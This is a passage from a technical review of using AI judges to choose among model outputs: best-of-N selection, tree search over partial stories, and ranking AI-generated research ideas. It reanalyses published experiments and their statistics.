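The selected edit had the best average rank in all three genres and for both models. Fitting a standard preference model to the three ranks suggests that it beat the random edit in about 67% of comparisons and the first draft in about 72%. Selection seems to have mattered more than editing, since the random edit ranked only 0.17 places above the first draft on average, while the selected edit ranked 0.51 places above the random one.

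However, Chakrabarty and colleagues first removed every edit that the reward model scored below the first draft, and apparently picked the random edit from the rest. An edit drawn from all 20 would probably have ranked lower. Selection may therefore account for even more of the improvement, and editing without selection may not have helped at all.

The writers agreed with the reward model more often when the difference in score was larger. When two texts were within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale, a writer preferred the higher-scoring one only 55% of the time. When the texts were more than three points apart, this rose to 80%. In a separate test, each edit by a professional raised the median score by about 0.2, so half a point is worth two or three edits. The best few of 20 edits are probably within about half a point of each other. If so, it hardly matters which of them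 the reward model ranks first, and most of the gain comes from avoiding the weaker ones.

In the bell-curve model, a judge whose pick from 20 candidates beats a random candidate 67% of the time has a within-prompt correlation of about 0.33. This underestimates the correlation, because the random edit had passed a filter and the writers' rankings contain noise, but it is far below the 0.69 that the reward model's 74% benchmark accuracy would imply. Much of that accuracy came from distinguishing human writing from AI writing, which doesn't help the reward model choose among 20 edits by one model.

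The conditions also favoured the reward model, because it learned from trained writers' edits and similar people ranked the results. On pairs of chatbot answers rated by crowd voters, its accuracy was barely above guessing, so ordinary readers might see a smaller gain. The experiment tested only one judge and one number of candidates, so it doesn't show how a general-purpose model with a judging prompt would have done, or whether five edits would have been nearly as good as 20.

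Fein and colleagues also checked the reward models they had trained on Reddit votes. In an online study, people's preferences among new model-written stories agreed with the reward models' rankings. This suggests that a judge trained on human-written stories can still be useful when a model writes all the candidates. But the agreement doesn't establish how much better the top-ranked story is than a random one.

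### Slide decks, spreadsheets and reports

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, tested AI models on professional work in 44 occupations. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, which take an expert about seven hours on average, and supplied their own finished work. Other experts then compared a model's work with the professional's without knowing which was which.

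In one experiment, GPT-5 attempted each task four times, and a GPT-5 judge received the request, the reference files and all four submissions and picked the best. At the same time, the researchers also let the system fetch material from the web and added a long prompt with instructions to check its layouts by turning each page into an image. GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points, and the researchers attribute this gain to prompting.

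The share of runs in which the system looked at images of its own work rose from 15% to 97%. Choosing among four independent attempts could have raised it to 48% at most, so the prompt must have had a large effect. The share of PowerPoint files with severe formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, but this is less informative, because a judge that always spotted such errors could have reduced it to 55% just by choosing among four independent attempts. Best-of-4 may therefore have produced much of the five-point gain, none of it, or even a small loss. Only testing the system with and without selection could settle this.

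The accuracy of the GPT-5 judge is also unknown. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a separate model to imitate the experts' comparisons, and it agreed with them 66% of the time, compared with 71% between two experts. Given that level of agreement between experts, a judge that always sided with the majority of experts could match an individual expert up to 82% of the time, leaving aside ties. The trained model may therefore be well short of what is possible. Four submissions from one system are probably also harder to tell apart than a model's work and a professional's.

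Even a mediocre automated judge could be valuable for such work because people take so long to select the best output. An expert needed 109 minutes on average to review one submission and 404 minutes to do the task. At that rate, reviewing four submissions would take 436 minutes, longer than doing the task itself.

### General requests scored by another model

*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested best-of-N selection on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests in which a language model compares each response with one from a baseline model. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model tuned by Nvidia generated the responses, and a reward model from the same family picked the best one.

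They also built a system that revises responses before selection. A feedback model, trained on comments from human annotators, writes criticisms of a response, and an editing model rewrites the response to address them. The reward model then chooses among the rewritten versions. The benchmark scores were:

| Method | Arena Hard score |
|---|---|
| One response | 85.0 |
| Best of 2 | 86.4 |
| Best of 16 | 88.5 |
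| One response, revised once | 87.0 |
| Best of 16 revised responses | 90.2 |
| Best of 8 responses, each revised with more feedback | 91.0 |
| The same, with a newer selection model | 92.7 |

The 95% confidence intervals extend about 1.5 points either way, so the gain from two responses could be chance, but the gain from 16 probably isn't. Revising a single response did about as well as choosing between two. The system with eight responses and more feedback generated roughly as much text as best-of-16 and scored 2.5 points higher, so it helped to use some of that text for criticism and revision. The last row calls for a little more caution, because Wang and colleagues switched to the newer selection model after their initial experiments, as they had noticed that the first one didn't always choose well.

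These scores are weak evidence about writing, because Arena Hard contains many mathematics, coding and logic problems. One request is about how memory affects the performance of a cloud program. A good response to such a request may be one without technical errors, and a reward model may recognise such a response more easily than a good paragraph of fiction.

Whether a change looks like an improvement can depend on the benchmark. When the generator criticised and edited its own responses without the specially trained models, its AlpacaEval score rose from 57.6 to 64.6, but its Arena Hard score fell from 85.0 to 84.6. Its responses on a third benchmark became about 60% longer. Wang and colleagues suggest that self-editing works on AlpacaEval's easy requests but not on difficult ones. Alternatively, the two benchmarks' scorers may favour different qualities.

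They also had people compare the full system's responses with single responses to 50 requests. Three annotators judged each pair, and 44 pairs were usable. The system's response was better in 16 cases, about the same in 21 and worse in seven. If the two kinds of response were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 9% of the time. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, and it covers feedback, editing and selection together, not best-of-N alone.

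### Five responses in seven languages

Khairi and colleagues tested smaller searches on 498 difficult requests in each of seven languages. The judge chose from four random samples and the greedy response, which the user would have received without the search. GPT-4o then scored the selected response against one from Gemini 2.0 Flash, a stronger model than either generator.

They compared three ways of choosing. In the first, a reward model scored each response. In the second, Command A, a model with 111 billion parameters, wrote a checklist for the request and then picked one of the five responses in the same call. In the third, Command A compared the responses in pairs, both with one another and with three extra responses in another language. The win rates against Gemini were:

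| Generator and language | Greedy response | Reward model | Checklist | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B, English | 20.8% | 28.4% | 23.6% | 24.4% |
| Aya Expanse 8B, other languages | 25.8% | 32.7% | 30.9% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, English | 38.4% | 40.0% | 41.2% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, other languages | 42.1% | 48.1% | 47.1% | 48.4% |

Selection raised the win rate in all 12 cases. A win rate measured on 498 requests has a standard error of about two points, so Qwen's small gains in English could be due to chance. The gains in the other languages are more reliable because each is an average over six languages. Sampled responses also varied more in quality outside English, which probably gave selection more room to improve the result.

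The reward model's training data included GPT-4o's judgments of how much better one response was than another, so some of the measured gain could come from preferences the two models share. The effect was apparently not large, because Command A has no known link of this kind to GPT-4o, and its picks often scored as well as the reward model's or better. Both could still share preferences with GPT-4o that human readers don't have, and no people rated the selected responses.

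The same study also tested whether a strong model can choose among its own responses. Command A generated the candidates and picked the winner, which GPT-4o then compared with the greedy response. In languages other than English, the win rate rose by 10.7 points with the checklist method, 10.4 with pairwise comparisons and 7.5 with the reward model. In English, the gains were 6.0, 7.6 and 1.6 points. The same model can thus generate and judge the responses, at least when it is this large.

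Drawing as many as 40 responses didn't necessarily raise win rates much, so most of the benefit may come from the first few. On school mathematics problems, choosing among five attempts raised Aya's accuracy outside English from 69.6% to as much as 79.1%. A program checked those answers against the correct ones, so shared taste can't have inflated that gain.

### Stories chosen by the model that wrote them

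For fiction, Motwani and colleagues tested the setup that needs the fewest resources, in which the same model both writes and judges the stories. Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters each wrote several stories per prompt and picked a winner by round robin. GPT-5.2 then compared the winner with five other stories held back for the same prompt.

The selected story won more than half of its comparisons even when the model chose from only two. The win rate rose with every increase in $N$ and was always higher for the larger model. This is good evidence that even small models can recognise some of the qualities that GPT-5.2 rates highly in a story. The scoring model came from a different developer, so the test isn't circular, but no humans rated the selected stories.

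For two drafts, their paper also gives an exact expression for the gain that doesn't require a bell curve. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in quality between the two drafts, and let $a$ be the judge's accuracy, counting each pair in proportion to the size of the difference. Then

$$\text{gain} = \mathbb{E}|\Delta| \times \left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

If two garage stories differ by 1.1 points on average and the judge's accuracy is 65%, letting the judge choose gains about 0.17 points over a random pick. Even a perfect judge would gain half the average difference, because a random pick is already right half the time. The gain becomes negative if the judge gets the large differences wrong. The larger Qwen model's advantage could come from more varied stories, better judgment or both, and the win rates alone aren't enough to tell which.

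People rated stories in this study only after Motwani and colleagues had used the model's own comparisons to train it. Three professionals compared 500 pairs each and preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time, which suggests that the model's preferences contain information about what people like. This result doesn't measure the gain from best-of-N, because training changes the model over more than a thousand steps, while best-of-N only chooses among stories that the untrained model can already write.

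The trained model's measured gain also depended on the scorer. On one benchmark, its stories beat the untrained model's in 69% of comparisons when GPT-5.2 was the judge, 65% with DeepSeek V3.2 and 59% with Claude 4.5 Opus. When Claude scored stories one at a time, the trained model's average was slightly lower than the untrained model's, at 40.0 out of 100 compared with 40.8.

### Medical and scientific advice

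Best-of-N produced a larger improvement on medical and scientific questions in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, but the judges and the grader both used lists of what a good answer should contain, so their scores were bound to agree more than those of two models with no shared criteria. Some of that agreement is legitimate, since both models should reward a warning about a drug interaction if it is on a list. But the grades don't show whether patients would find the selected answer clearer or whether clinicians would choose it.

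Motwani and colleagues provide indirect evidence about how to judge advice. They trained a Qwen model on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, using general criteria such as factual correctness and recognising emergencies. The model improved by 14.6% when the judge compared answers in pairs and by 13.4% when it marked them separately. On stories, switching from pairs to separate marks lowered the trained model's win rate over the untrained one from 74% to 56%. Separate marks need far fewer calls to the judge and may be good enough for choosing among pieces of advice, but these results come from training, and a direct test of selection could turn out differently.

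Specific criteria also seem to help. Training on a fixed list of general criteria improved the HealthBench score by 8.3%, while training on lists written for each conversation improved it by 13.5%. The general criteria did as well as the specific lists when they were introduced one at a time, with pairwise comparisons. A user who can't write a detailed list for every question might therefore get useful selections from general criteria, if the judge applies them well.

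### The gains on one scale

The benchmarks are hard to compare directly because a system that already wins 85% of its comparisons has less room to improve than one that wins 40%. A rough correction uses log-odds. If selection raises a system's log-odds of beating a fixed opponent from $\ell_0$ to $\ell_1$, the standard preference model predicts that the selected response beats the original one with probability

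$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell_1-\ell_0)}}.$$

For example, the increase from 85.0 to 88.5 on Arena Hard raises the log-odds from 1.73 to 2.04, which implies a win rate of 58% over a single response. Most of the figures below are calculated the same way. The two human evaluations, in the first and fourth rows, compared responses directly, and ties count as half a win.

| Experiment | Scorer | Win rate over the unselected text |
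|---|---|---|
| 20 edits, Chakrabarty and colleagues | Professional writers | About 67% |
| Best of 16, Wang and colleagues | Language model | 58% |
| Feedback, editing and selection, Wang and colleagues | Language model | 64% to 69% |
| Feedback, editing and selection, Wang and colleagues | People | 60% |
| Best of 5 with Aya, other languages, Khairi and colleagues | GPT-4o | 56% to 59% |
| Best of 5 with Qwen, English, Khairi and colleagues | GPT-4o | 50% to 53% |
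| Best of 4 with a new prompt and web access, Patwardhan and colleagues | Professionals | About 55% |

With a perfect judge and a perfect scorer, the best of five drafts would beat a fresh draft 83% of the time. It would win 73% of the time with a within-prompt correlation of 0.7, and 59% with a correlation of 0.27. The results for five responses are therefore about what a weak judge would achieve, although noise in GPT-4o's verdicts and the stronger greedy baseline also lower them.

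The largest gain measured by human raters comes from a judge trained on professional writers' edits. The writers who later ranked the texts probably shared those professionals' standards, so the gain is fairly well established for short passages judged by professional writers. Gains on general requests are smaller but appear with several generators and selection methods, mostly with language models as scorers. No one has measured how much selection itself improves professional documents.

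None of these experiments had people compare the story a prompted judge picked from several separately written ones with a random story from the same set. A user of the garage-story search would most want to know the result of that comparison. The test wouldn't have to be very large, since about 300 comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting a preference if readers chose the judge's pick 58% of the time. Chakrabarty and colleagues already collected 300 rankings from their nine writers.

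## Tree search over unfinished texts

Best-of-N finishes every draft before judging any of them, so a draft that goes wrong in its first paragraph takes as much compute as one that doesn't. In tree search, the judge scores unfinished texts, and the software uses more of its compute to continue the promising ones. The request is the root of the tree, each branch is one way of continuing the text, and a complete story is a path from the root to a tip.

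### Growing a story in rounds

The usual version for stories is Monte Carlo tree search, best known from the Go program AlphaGo. Each point in the tree, or node, holds the story so far, a count of how often the search has passed through it, and the total of the scores from those visits. A round has four steps:

1. Start at the root and follow the most promising branch at each fork, until there is room for a new continuation.
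2. Have the generator write one, such as the brothers finding a box of letters.
3. Have the judge score the story so far.
4. Add the score to the total of every node on the path back to the root, and add one visit to each.

After a fixed number of rounds, the software returns the best complete story. A Go program can play on from any position to find out who wins, but stories have no such result, so the search uses the judge's score instead. *Narrative Studio* (Ghaffari and Hokamp, 2025) stays a little closer to the original method. Its generator writes a few further events before the judge gives a score, and the software then discards those events.

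The first step needs a rule for what counts as promising. Always following the highest average would abandon a branch after one unlucky score. The standard rule, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), follows the branch with the highest value of

$$\frac{W}{n} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}},$$

where $W$ is the branch's total score, $n$ is its number of visits, $N$ is the number of visits to the node it grows from, and $c$ sets how strongly the search favours neglected branches. A branch with no visits goes first. Suppose the search has passed through one opening of the garage story ten times, with scores out of ten and $c = 1$:

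| Continuation | Visits | Average score | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The brothers argue over the lathe | 6 | 7.2 | 0.62 | 7.82 |
| They find the letters | 3 | 6.9 | 0.88 | 7.78 |
| They drink warm beer | 1 | 6.5 | 1.52 | 8.02 |

The search chooses the beer branch, despite its low average, because one score is weak evidence of a branch's quality. If the next score there is 5.5, the branch's average drops to 6.0 and its total to 7.09, so the search returns to the lathe branch in the following round.

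The choice of $c$ can change the result. *BiT-MCTS* (Li, Zhang and Wan, 2026), a system for writing Chinese fiction, uses a setting equivalent to $c = 0.71$ with scores out of ten. With that setting, the search in the example would move to the lathe immediately, by 7.64 to 7.57.

### Beam search and outlines

Beam search is simpler than UCT. It keeps only the best few partial texts at each stage and deletes the rest, so unlike UCT it can't return to a branch that started badly. In *Tree of Thoughts*, an early and influential paper on tree search with language models, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) used beam search for creative writing, keeping only one candidate at each stage. GPT-4 wrote five short plans and voted five times on which was best, then wrote five passages from the winning plan and voted again.

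Searching over prose takes a lot of computation, so most story systems search over plots. Li and colleagues start from the story's climax. They use one tree to add events after it and a second to add events before it, and a model then revises the outline and writes the story. *COS(M+O)S* (Materzok, 2025) searches over plots of 32 bullet points. An outline is quick to write and lets the judge consider the whole plot, but a search over outlines can't select for good sentences.

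*AlphaContext* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) generates scenarios about the future for tests of students' creativity. It plans an outline, then runs a tree search over the prose one sentence at a time.

### What choosing in stages can gain

There is a good theoretical case for selecting early. Suppose a story has $T$ parts that contribute equally and independently to its quality. The generator writes $N$ versions of each part, and the judge picks one before the next part begins. This takes as much writing as $N$ complete drafts. The spread in quality among versions of one part is only $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$, but the judge gets to choose $T$ times, so a perfect judge gains

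$$T \times \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}} \times m_N = \sqrt{T}\,\sigma\, m_N .$$

With four parts, that is twice the gain from best-of-N.

An imperfect judge benefits less, because versions of one part are harder to tell apart than complete drafts. If the judge's errors are as large for a part as for a whole draft, and $\rho$ is its correlation with quality among whole drafts, the gain becomes

$$\frac{\rho\,\sigma\, m_N}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2\,(1-1/T)}} .$$

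For a spread of one point and eight versions, the gains in points are:

| Judge's correlation $\rho$ | Best of eight drafts | Best of eight at each of four stages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.42 | 2.85 |

Choosing in stages improves the results a lot with a good judge but hardly at all with a weak one, even though it uses 32 scores instead of eight.

A puzzle used by Yao and colleagues, in which four numbers must be combined with basic arithmetic to make 24, comes close to the favourable case. GPT-4 solved 4% of the puzzles when it wrote out its steps once. It solved 49% when it made 100 attempts and a perfect checker picked a correct one. Tree search that kept five partial solutions at each step solved 74%. About 60% of single attempts went wrong at the first step, and the model could often tell that the remaining numbers couldn't make 24 by trying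 a few calculations.

### Judging a story before it ends

Stories are harder, because the judge has to predict the quality of the finished text from a fragment. If an opening explains a quarter of the variance in final quality, even a perfect assessment of the opening has a correlation of 0.5 with the quality of the finished story.

Some good openings also look bad until the reader knows the ending. Suppose the garage story begins with a flat list of tools, and only the last page shows that one brother has been reading out the labels to put off leaving. A judge might give the complete story a 9 but the opening only a 5, in which case beam search would discard the story at the first stage.

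Materzok found that a judge scored partial plots more accurately as the plots became more complete, so he gave no scores until the halfway point. The search tried up to 300 first steps to make up for the lack of early guidance. Materzok also reports a correlation of 0.95 between a partial plot's score and the average score the search later gave its branch. This is weak evidence that early scores predict quality, because the average includes the early score and all the scores come from the same judge.

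Another remedy is to look ahead. In AlphaContext, the generator writes a short continuation whenever a fragment scores below a threshold, so a slow start isn't rejected on its first score. The search by Li and colleagues looks up to three events ahead but stops as soon as one lowers the score, so it can't find a plot whose score falls before it recovers. Even so, when they replaced this rule with a fixed look-ahead and a model's prediction of when the plot should end, the altered system lost 58% of its comparisons.

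A language model judging unfinished work can mistakenly reject a correct partial solution. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 solve crosswords and abandon a partly filled grid if it judged a remaining clue impossible. GPT-4 sometimes rejected correct grids because it didn't recognise a rare word, such as "agend", an old form of "agendum". Without this rule, the search did worse overall but reached the solutions to three puzzles that it had missed with the rule.

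General-purpose judges may be poorly suited to scoring fragments. On reasoning and coding tasks, Zhou and colleagues found that judges guided beam search less well than reward models trained to score individual steps.

### Lucky scores and shared openings

Tree search also gives the judge more chances to score a text too high by mistake. Li and colleagues' system runs 50 rounds in each of its two trees. Each round can add one event and look three events further ahead, so the judge may give up to 400 scores for one story. If the errors in those scores were independent, the largest overestimate would be about three standard deviations.

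Averaging the scores along a branch should reduce such errors, but the texts on a branch overlap. If the judge overrates a profound-sounding first paragraph, it probably overrates every story that begins with it, so each time the search returns to that branch, the new score seems to confirm the mistake. This error cancels when the judge compares two continuations of the same paragraph, but not when it compares them with a story that starts differently. Materzok warns that scores of partial plots can drift in this way and that a search can exploit them.

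Shared text also reduces variety. If eight complete stories have the same first half, a reader who dislikes the opening will probably dislike all eight. If each half contributes equally and independently to quality, the spread in quality among these stories is only 71% as large as among eight separate drafts.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

Whether tree search is worthwhile depends on how it compares with best-of-N at the same cost. None of the five story-search papers clearly establishes this:

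| Experiment | Compared with | Best-of-N at equal cost | Who measured the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Single passages, repeated revision | No | GPT-4, some of the researchers |
| Ghaffari and Hokamp | Random choice of events | No | o1 |
| Materzok | Single plots | No | GPT-4o, o1 |
| Li and colleagues | Best-of-N, beam search, other story systems | Unclear | Qwen3-Max, and people for the other systems |
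| Wang and colleagues, AlphaContext | Single texts, other writing systems | No | DeepSeek-V3.1, and people for two models |

In the *Tree of Thoughts* writing task, GPT-4 received four random sentences and had to write four paragraphs, each ending with one of them. GPT-4 then scored the passages for coherence out of ten. Tree search averaged 7.56, compared with 6.93 when GPT-4 wrote only one plan and one passage. Some of the researchers also compared 100 pairs of passages without knowing which method had produced which. They preferred the tree-search passage in 41 pairs and the other in 21, and found 38 about equal.

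Counting ties as half, that is a 60% win rate. The search wrote five plans and five passages. Picking the best of five finished drafts would win about 59% of the time with a judge whose correlation is only 0.27, so plain best-of-5 might have done as well. Revising a single passage up to five times scored 7.67, slightly higher than tree search.

Ghaffari and Hokamp used tree search to continue 20 openings from children's stories. All four versions of the search beat random choice on every quality that o1 scored, which suggests that the search's own scores were a better guide than chance, by another model's standard. This result doesn't show that using those scores in a tree search works better than using them to choose among complete stories.

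Materzok used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters as the generator and a statistical classifier as the judge. One of the classifier's main features rewards moderately surprising words, those with a probability of around one in 16. Over 18 prompts, GPT-4o rated the search's best plots 0.59 standard deviations above single outputs from the same model, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.09). In direct comparisons, o1 put the advantage at 1.5 standard deviations. Some of the advantage may come from training, because the generator had already learned from earlier searches in two of the three rounds. Formatting may also have contributed. In the comparison that Materzok prints, the search's plot is a bulleted list and the single output is ordinary prose, though the prompt told o1 to ignore this difference.

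The search took a lot of computation. It scored over 52,000 partial plots, or about 2,900 per prompt. If a plot takes eight steps, as the timing of the first complete ones suggests, the search generated as much text per prompt as about 360 complete plots. Picking the best of 360 complete plots would gain 0.59 standard deviations with a correlation of just 0.2. The correlation would have to be higher to match that gain if, as seems likely, Materzok's standard deviation includes differences between prompts.

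Eight of Materzok's acquaintances also compared the plots that the classifier had scored highest and lowest, and 20 of their 30 choices matched the classifier's. This comparison tests the classifier as a judge but doesn't measure how much the search improves on a single output.

Li and colleagues come closest to the right comparison. When they replaced their tree search with best-of-N, the resulting stories lost 69.5% of comparisons with the full system's, as judged by Qwen3-Max. With beam search, they lost 65.5%. But the paper gives neither N nor the compute each method used, so the tree search may have used more. With no search, the loss rate was 83.5% (the paper prints an average of 93.5%, but its ten figures average 83.5%). Best-of-N therefore achieved about half the gain from tree search on the log-odds scale. Removing the revision of the outline led to a loss rate of 94%, higher than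 removing the search.

Six literature students and two teachers ranked stories from the full system and two rivals on 20 themes. They ranked the full system's story first for overall quality 49% of the time, compared with 36% and 15% for the rivals. One rival, a version of *Narrative Studio*, also uses tree search and did better than the full system on creativity. The full system's stories were also longer, averaging about 8,100 tokens compared with 4,200 and 5,900. The full system still won on most qualities when all stories had to be 3,000 to 5,000 words long, though apparently only a model judged that test. The human judges did not compare tree search with best-of-N.

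The strongest human preference is for AlphaContext. Three raters preferred its scenarios in 62% of comparisons with GPT-5.1 and preferred GPT-5.1's in about 13%, a win rate of roughly 75% if ties count as half. AlphaContext used 12,900 tokens per scenario and GPT-5.1 used 2,400, so best-of-5 with GPT-5.1 would have used about as many tokens as AlphaContext. Best-of-5 would need a judge with a correlation of about 0.7 to match AlphaContext, so AlphaContext would probably keep some of its lead if the judge were weaker.

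It is less clear how much of the lead comes from the tree search, because AlphaContext also plans an outline and then repeatedly rewrites the scenarios, keeping the best in each style. Averaged over six qualities, DeepSeek-V3.1 preferred the full system's scenarios to ones it had written itself 78% of the time. This fell to 71% without the tree search, 73% without the outline planner, and 70% without the rewriting stage. DeepSeek-V3.1 apparently also supplied the scores that guided the search, so these figures may be partly circular.

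## Choosing among research ideas

Research ideation is the hardest case for search with a judge because the quality of an idea becomes clear only when someone carries it out, which can take months. Readers can evaluate a finished story from the page, but a judge choosing among research proposals has to predict how the research will turn out. Expert reviewers are predicting too, so even perfect agreement with them wouldn't show that the judge predicts well.

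### Four thousand ideas per topic

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran the founding study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, to find out whether a language model could propose research as good as an expert's. To keep the ideas easy to test, they asked only for new ways of prompting language models, on seven topics, including coding, factuality and bias. Forty-nine researchers wrote one proposal each, taking 5.5 hours on average, and an AI agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote competing proposals on the same topics.

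The agent worked by generating far too many ideas and then selecting. For each topic it wrote 4,000 short ideas, with related papers and the titles of its own earlier ideas in the prompt so that it would avoid repeating itself. It repeated itself anyway. After Si and colleagues removed every idea whose embedding was too similar to an earlier one, about 200 of the 4,000 were left. (Model-written ideas are also alike in kind: Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, found that 47% to 64% of them start from a need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of human ideas.)

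In the bell-curve model, the best of 4,000 independent ideas is about 3.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of 200 is about 2.7 above. With a perfect judge, losing 95% of the ideas to repetition would therefore reduce the possible gain by only a quarter. An inaccurate judge can easily reduce it by more.

To choose a judge, Si and colleagues took 1,200 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and rewrote them as proposals. Models were poor at predicting a paper's review score directly but better at comparing two papers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the accepted paper over the rejected one in 71.4% of pairs, and GPT-4o in 61.1%.

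The judge then compared the ideas in a Swiss tournament, a format borrowed from chess. Each round pairs ideas with similar numbers of wins so far, and the winner of each pair gets a point. Five rounds with 200 ideas take 500 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 19,900. The resulting ranking is coarse, with about six ideas finishing on five wins and about 31 on four. The study needed between four and eleven ideas per topic, so some of the ideas it selected had the same score as ideas it left out. One wrong verdict can also knock a good idea out of the top group. If the judge is right 71.4% of the time, the best idea wins all five rounds only 19% of the time.

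The ten conference papers that finished highest after five rounds had an average review score 1.73 points above that of the ten that finished lowest. The difference was 0.56 points after one round and 1.30 after six. Si and colleagues chose five rounds because it did best on this test, so the 1.73 is probably partly luck.

### The judge's picks and one author's picks

The study compared three sets of 49 ideas. One came from the human researchers and one from the top of the judge's ranking. For the third, the paper's first author went through the agent's ideas and picked the best by hand. A language model rewrote all the proposals in the same style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing where they came from, scoring each from 1 to 10:

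| Source of the ideas | Novelty | Excitement | Feasibility | Expected effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 4.84 | 4.55 | 6.61 | 5.13 | 4.68 |
| AI, chosen by the judge | 5.64 | 5.19 | 6.34 | 5.47 | 4.85 |
| AI, chosen by the author | 5.81 | 5.46 | 6.44 | 5.55 | 5.34 |

The main result was that reviewers found the AI ideas more novel than the human ones. The last two rows are more relevant to search. Ideas from the same pool scored 4.85 overall when the judge chose them and 5.34 when the author chose them.

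The two sets shared 17 ideas. Two random selections of this size would share about two, so the author and the judge clearly had some standards in common. The three groups add up to 337 reviews, but Si and colleagues collected only 298, so the reviews of the shared ideas were counted in both sets. The 0.49-point difference therefore comes entirely from the other 32 ideas in each set, where the author's picks scored about 0.75 points higher than the judge's.

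The person running the study did all the reranking. Si and colleagues also tested each AI set only against the human ideas, not against the other AI set. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that chance alone would produce a difference this large between the two AI sets a few per cent of the time. The author's advantage is probably real, but another expert might have done better or worse.

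A bigger gap here is that nobody reviewed a random sample from the pool. The judge's picks scored 4.85, but a random idea might have scored 4.2 or 4.8. The study therefore shows that the judge could have chosen better ideas, but not how much better its picks were than random ones.

### Model evaluators and reviewers

Si and colleagues measured how well reviewers agreed by splitting each idea's reviewers into two halves. They used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, then checked how often the other half put an idea on the same side. For the model evaluators, they used the average of all the reviews to define the two quarters. Guessing would give 50% in either case:

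| Evaluator | Agreement with reviewers |
|---|---|
| The other half of the reviewers | 56.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, comparing pairs | 53.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, giving marks | 51.7% |
| GPT-4o, giving marks | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o, comparing pairs | 45.0% |
| Reviewer from the AI Scientist, an automated research system | 43.3% |

All five models did worse than the reviewers, even though the average of all the reviews is a less noisy target than the average of half of them. But the test was probably too small to distinguish the best model from the reviewers or from a coin toss. Every model's percentage is a whole number of sixtieths, which suggests that the test had about 60 ideas and a standard error of about six points.

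The reviewers' low agreement is more striking. On the same measure, reviewers of finished papers reached 66.0% at one conference and 71.9% at another. The obvious explanation, which Si and colleagues also give, is that finished papers include results. The same difference may explain why Claude's accuracy was 71.4% on the conference papers but close to chance on proposals, because rewriting a completed paper as a proposal can leave traces of what worked.

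### Forty-three ideas carried out

A follow-up study tested how the ideas turned out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea on a topic they knew, 19 of them human and 24 AI-written. The researchers could change experimental details but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper, and 58 reviewers then scored the papers and code without knowing the source of the idea. The average scores before and after were:

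| Score | Human ideas, proposal | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, proposal | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas fell further than the human ideas on all four scores, and this is unlikely to be due to chance. They also ended up below the human ideas on all four, but when each project is counted once, those final differences are small enough to be due to chance.

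The researchers' execution doesn't seem to be at fault. Reviewers found that the AI projects followed their original proposals as closely as the human ones did, and the code was equally good. The written reviews suggest a simpler cause, which is that reviewers of proposals tended to assume the method would work. One wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Once the experiments had been run, reviewers could see weak results, missing comparisons with existing methods and high running costs.

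Some AI proposals also required more work than anyone could do in three months. One called for native speakers of several languages to rate a model's outputs, which a reviewer found exciting. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, and a reviewer of the finished paper complained about that. Researchers dropped the planned human evaluation from six AI ideas in this way, but when Si and colleagues excluded those six, the AI ideas' scores still fell more than the human ideas' scores.

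Part of the fall may have occurred because the original scores were high partly by luck. The 24 AI ideas had averaged 5.38 as proposals, slightly above the average for either set of AI ideas in the first study (4.83 and 5.32 when each idea counts once). New reviewers would probably have scored the same proposals a little lower, but this could explain at most about half a point of the two-point fall.

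Selection may also have contributed. The AI ideas were chosen from a very large pool because they looked good as proposals, while 37 of the 49 human writers had come up with their idea on the spot. If the selector and the reviewers were impressed by the same features, selecting for those features would also inflate the reviewers' scores. Testing this would require carrying out some AI ideas that had not been selected.

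### What selecting on proposals can gain

Si and colleagues found little sign that the better proposals became the better projects, which is the test that matters for selection. Among the AI ideas, the correlation between an idea's score as a proposal and its score after execution was −0.09 overall, 0.17 for effectiveness and −0.32 for excitement. Among the human ideas, the overall correlation was 0.16.

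Proposals may still be informative despite these figures. With only 24 ideas, the measured correlation is −0.09, but the true one could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3. Noise in both sets of reviews also pulls the correlation towards zero, as does the earlier selection of the AI ideas. Very bad proposals would presumably have made bad projects.

Even so, the result changes what a good judge is worth. Suppose a judge's scores are related to an idea's eventual worth only through the impression that the proposal makes on reviewers. If the judge's correlation with that impression is $\rho_1$ and the impression's correlation with eventual worth is $\rho_2$, the judge's correlation with eventual worth is

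$$\rho = \rho_1\,\rho_2 .$$

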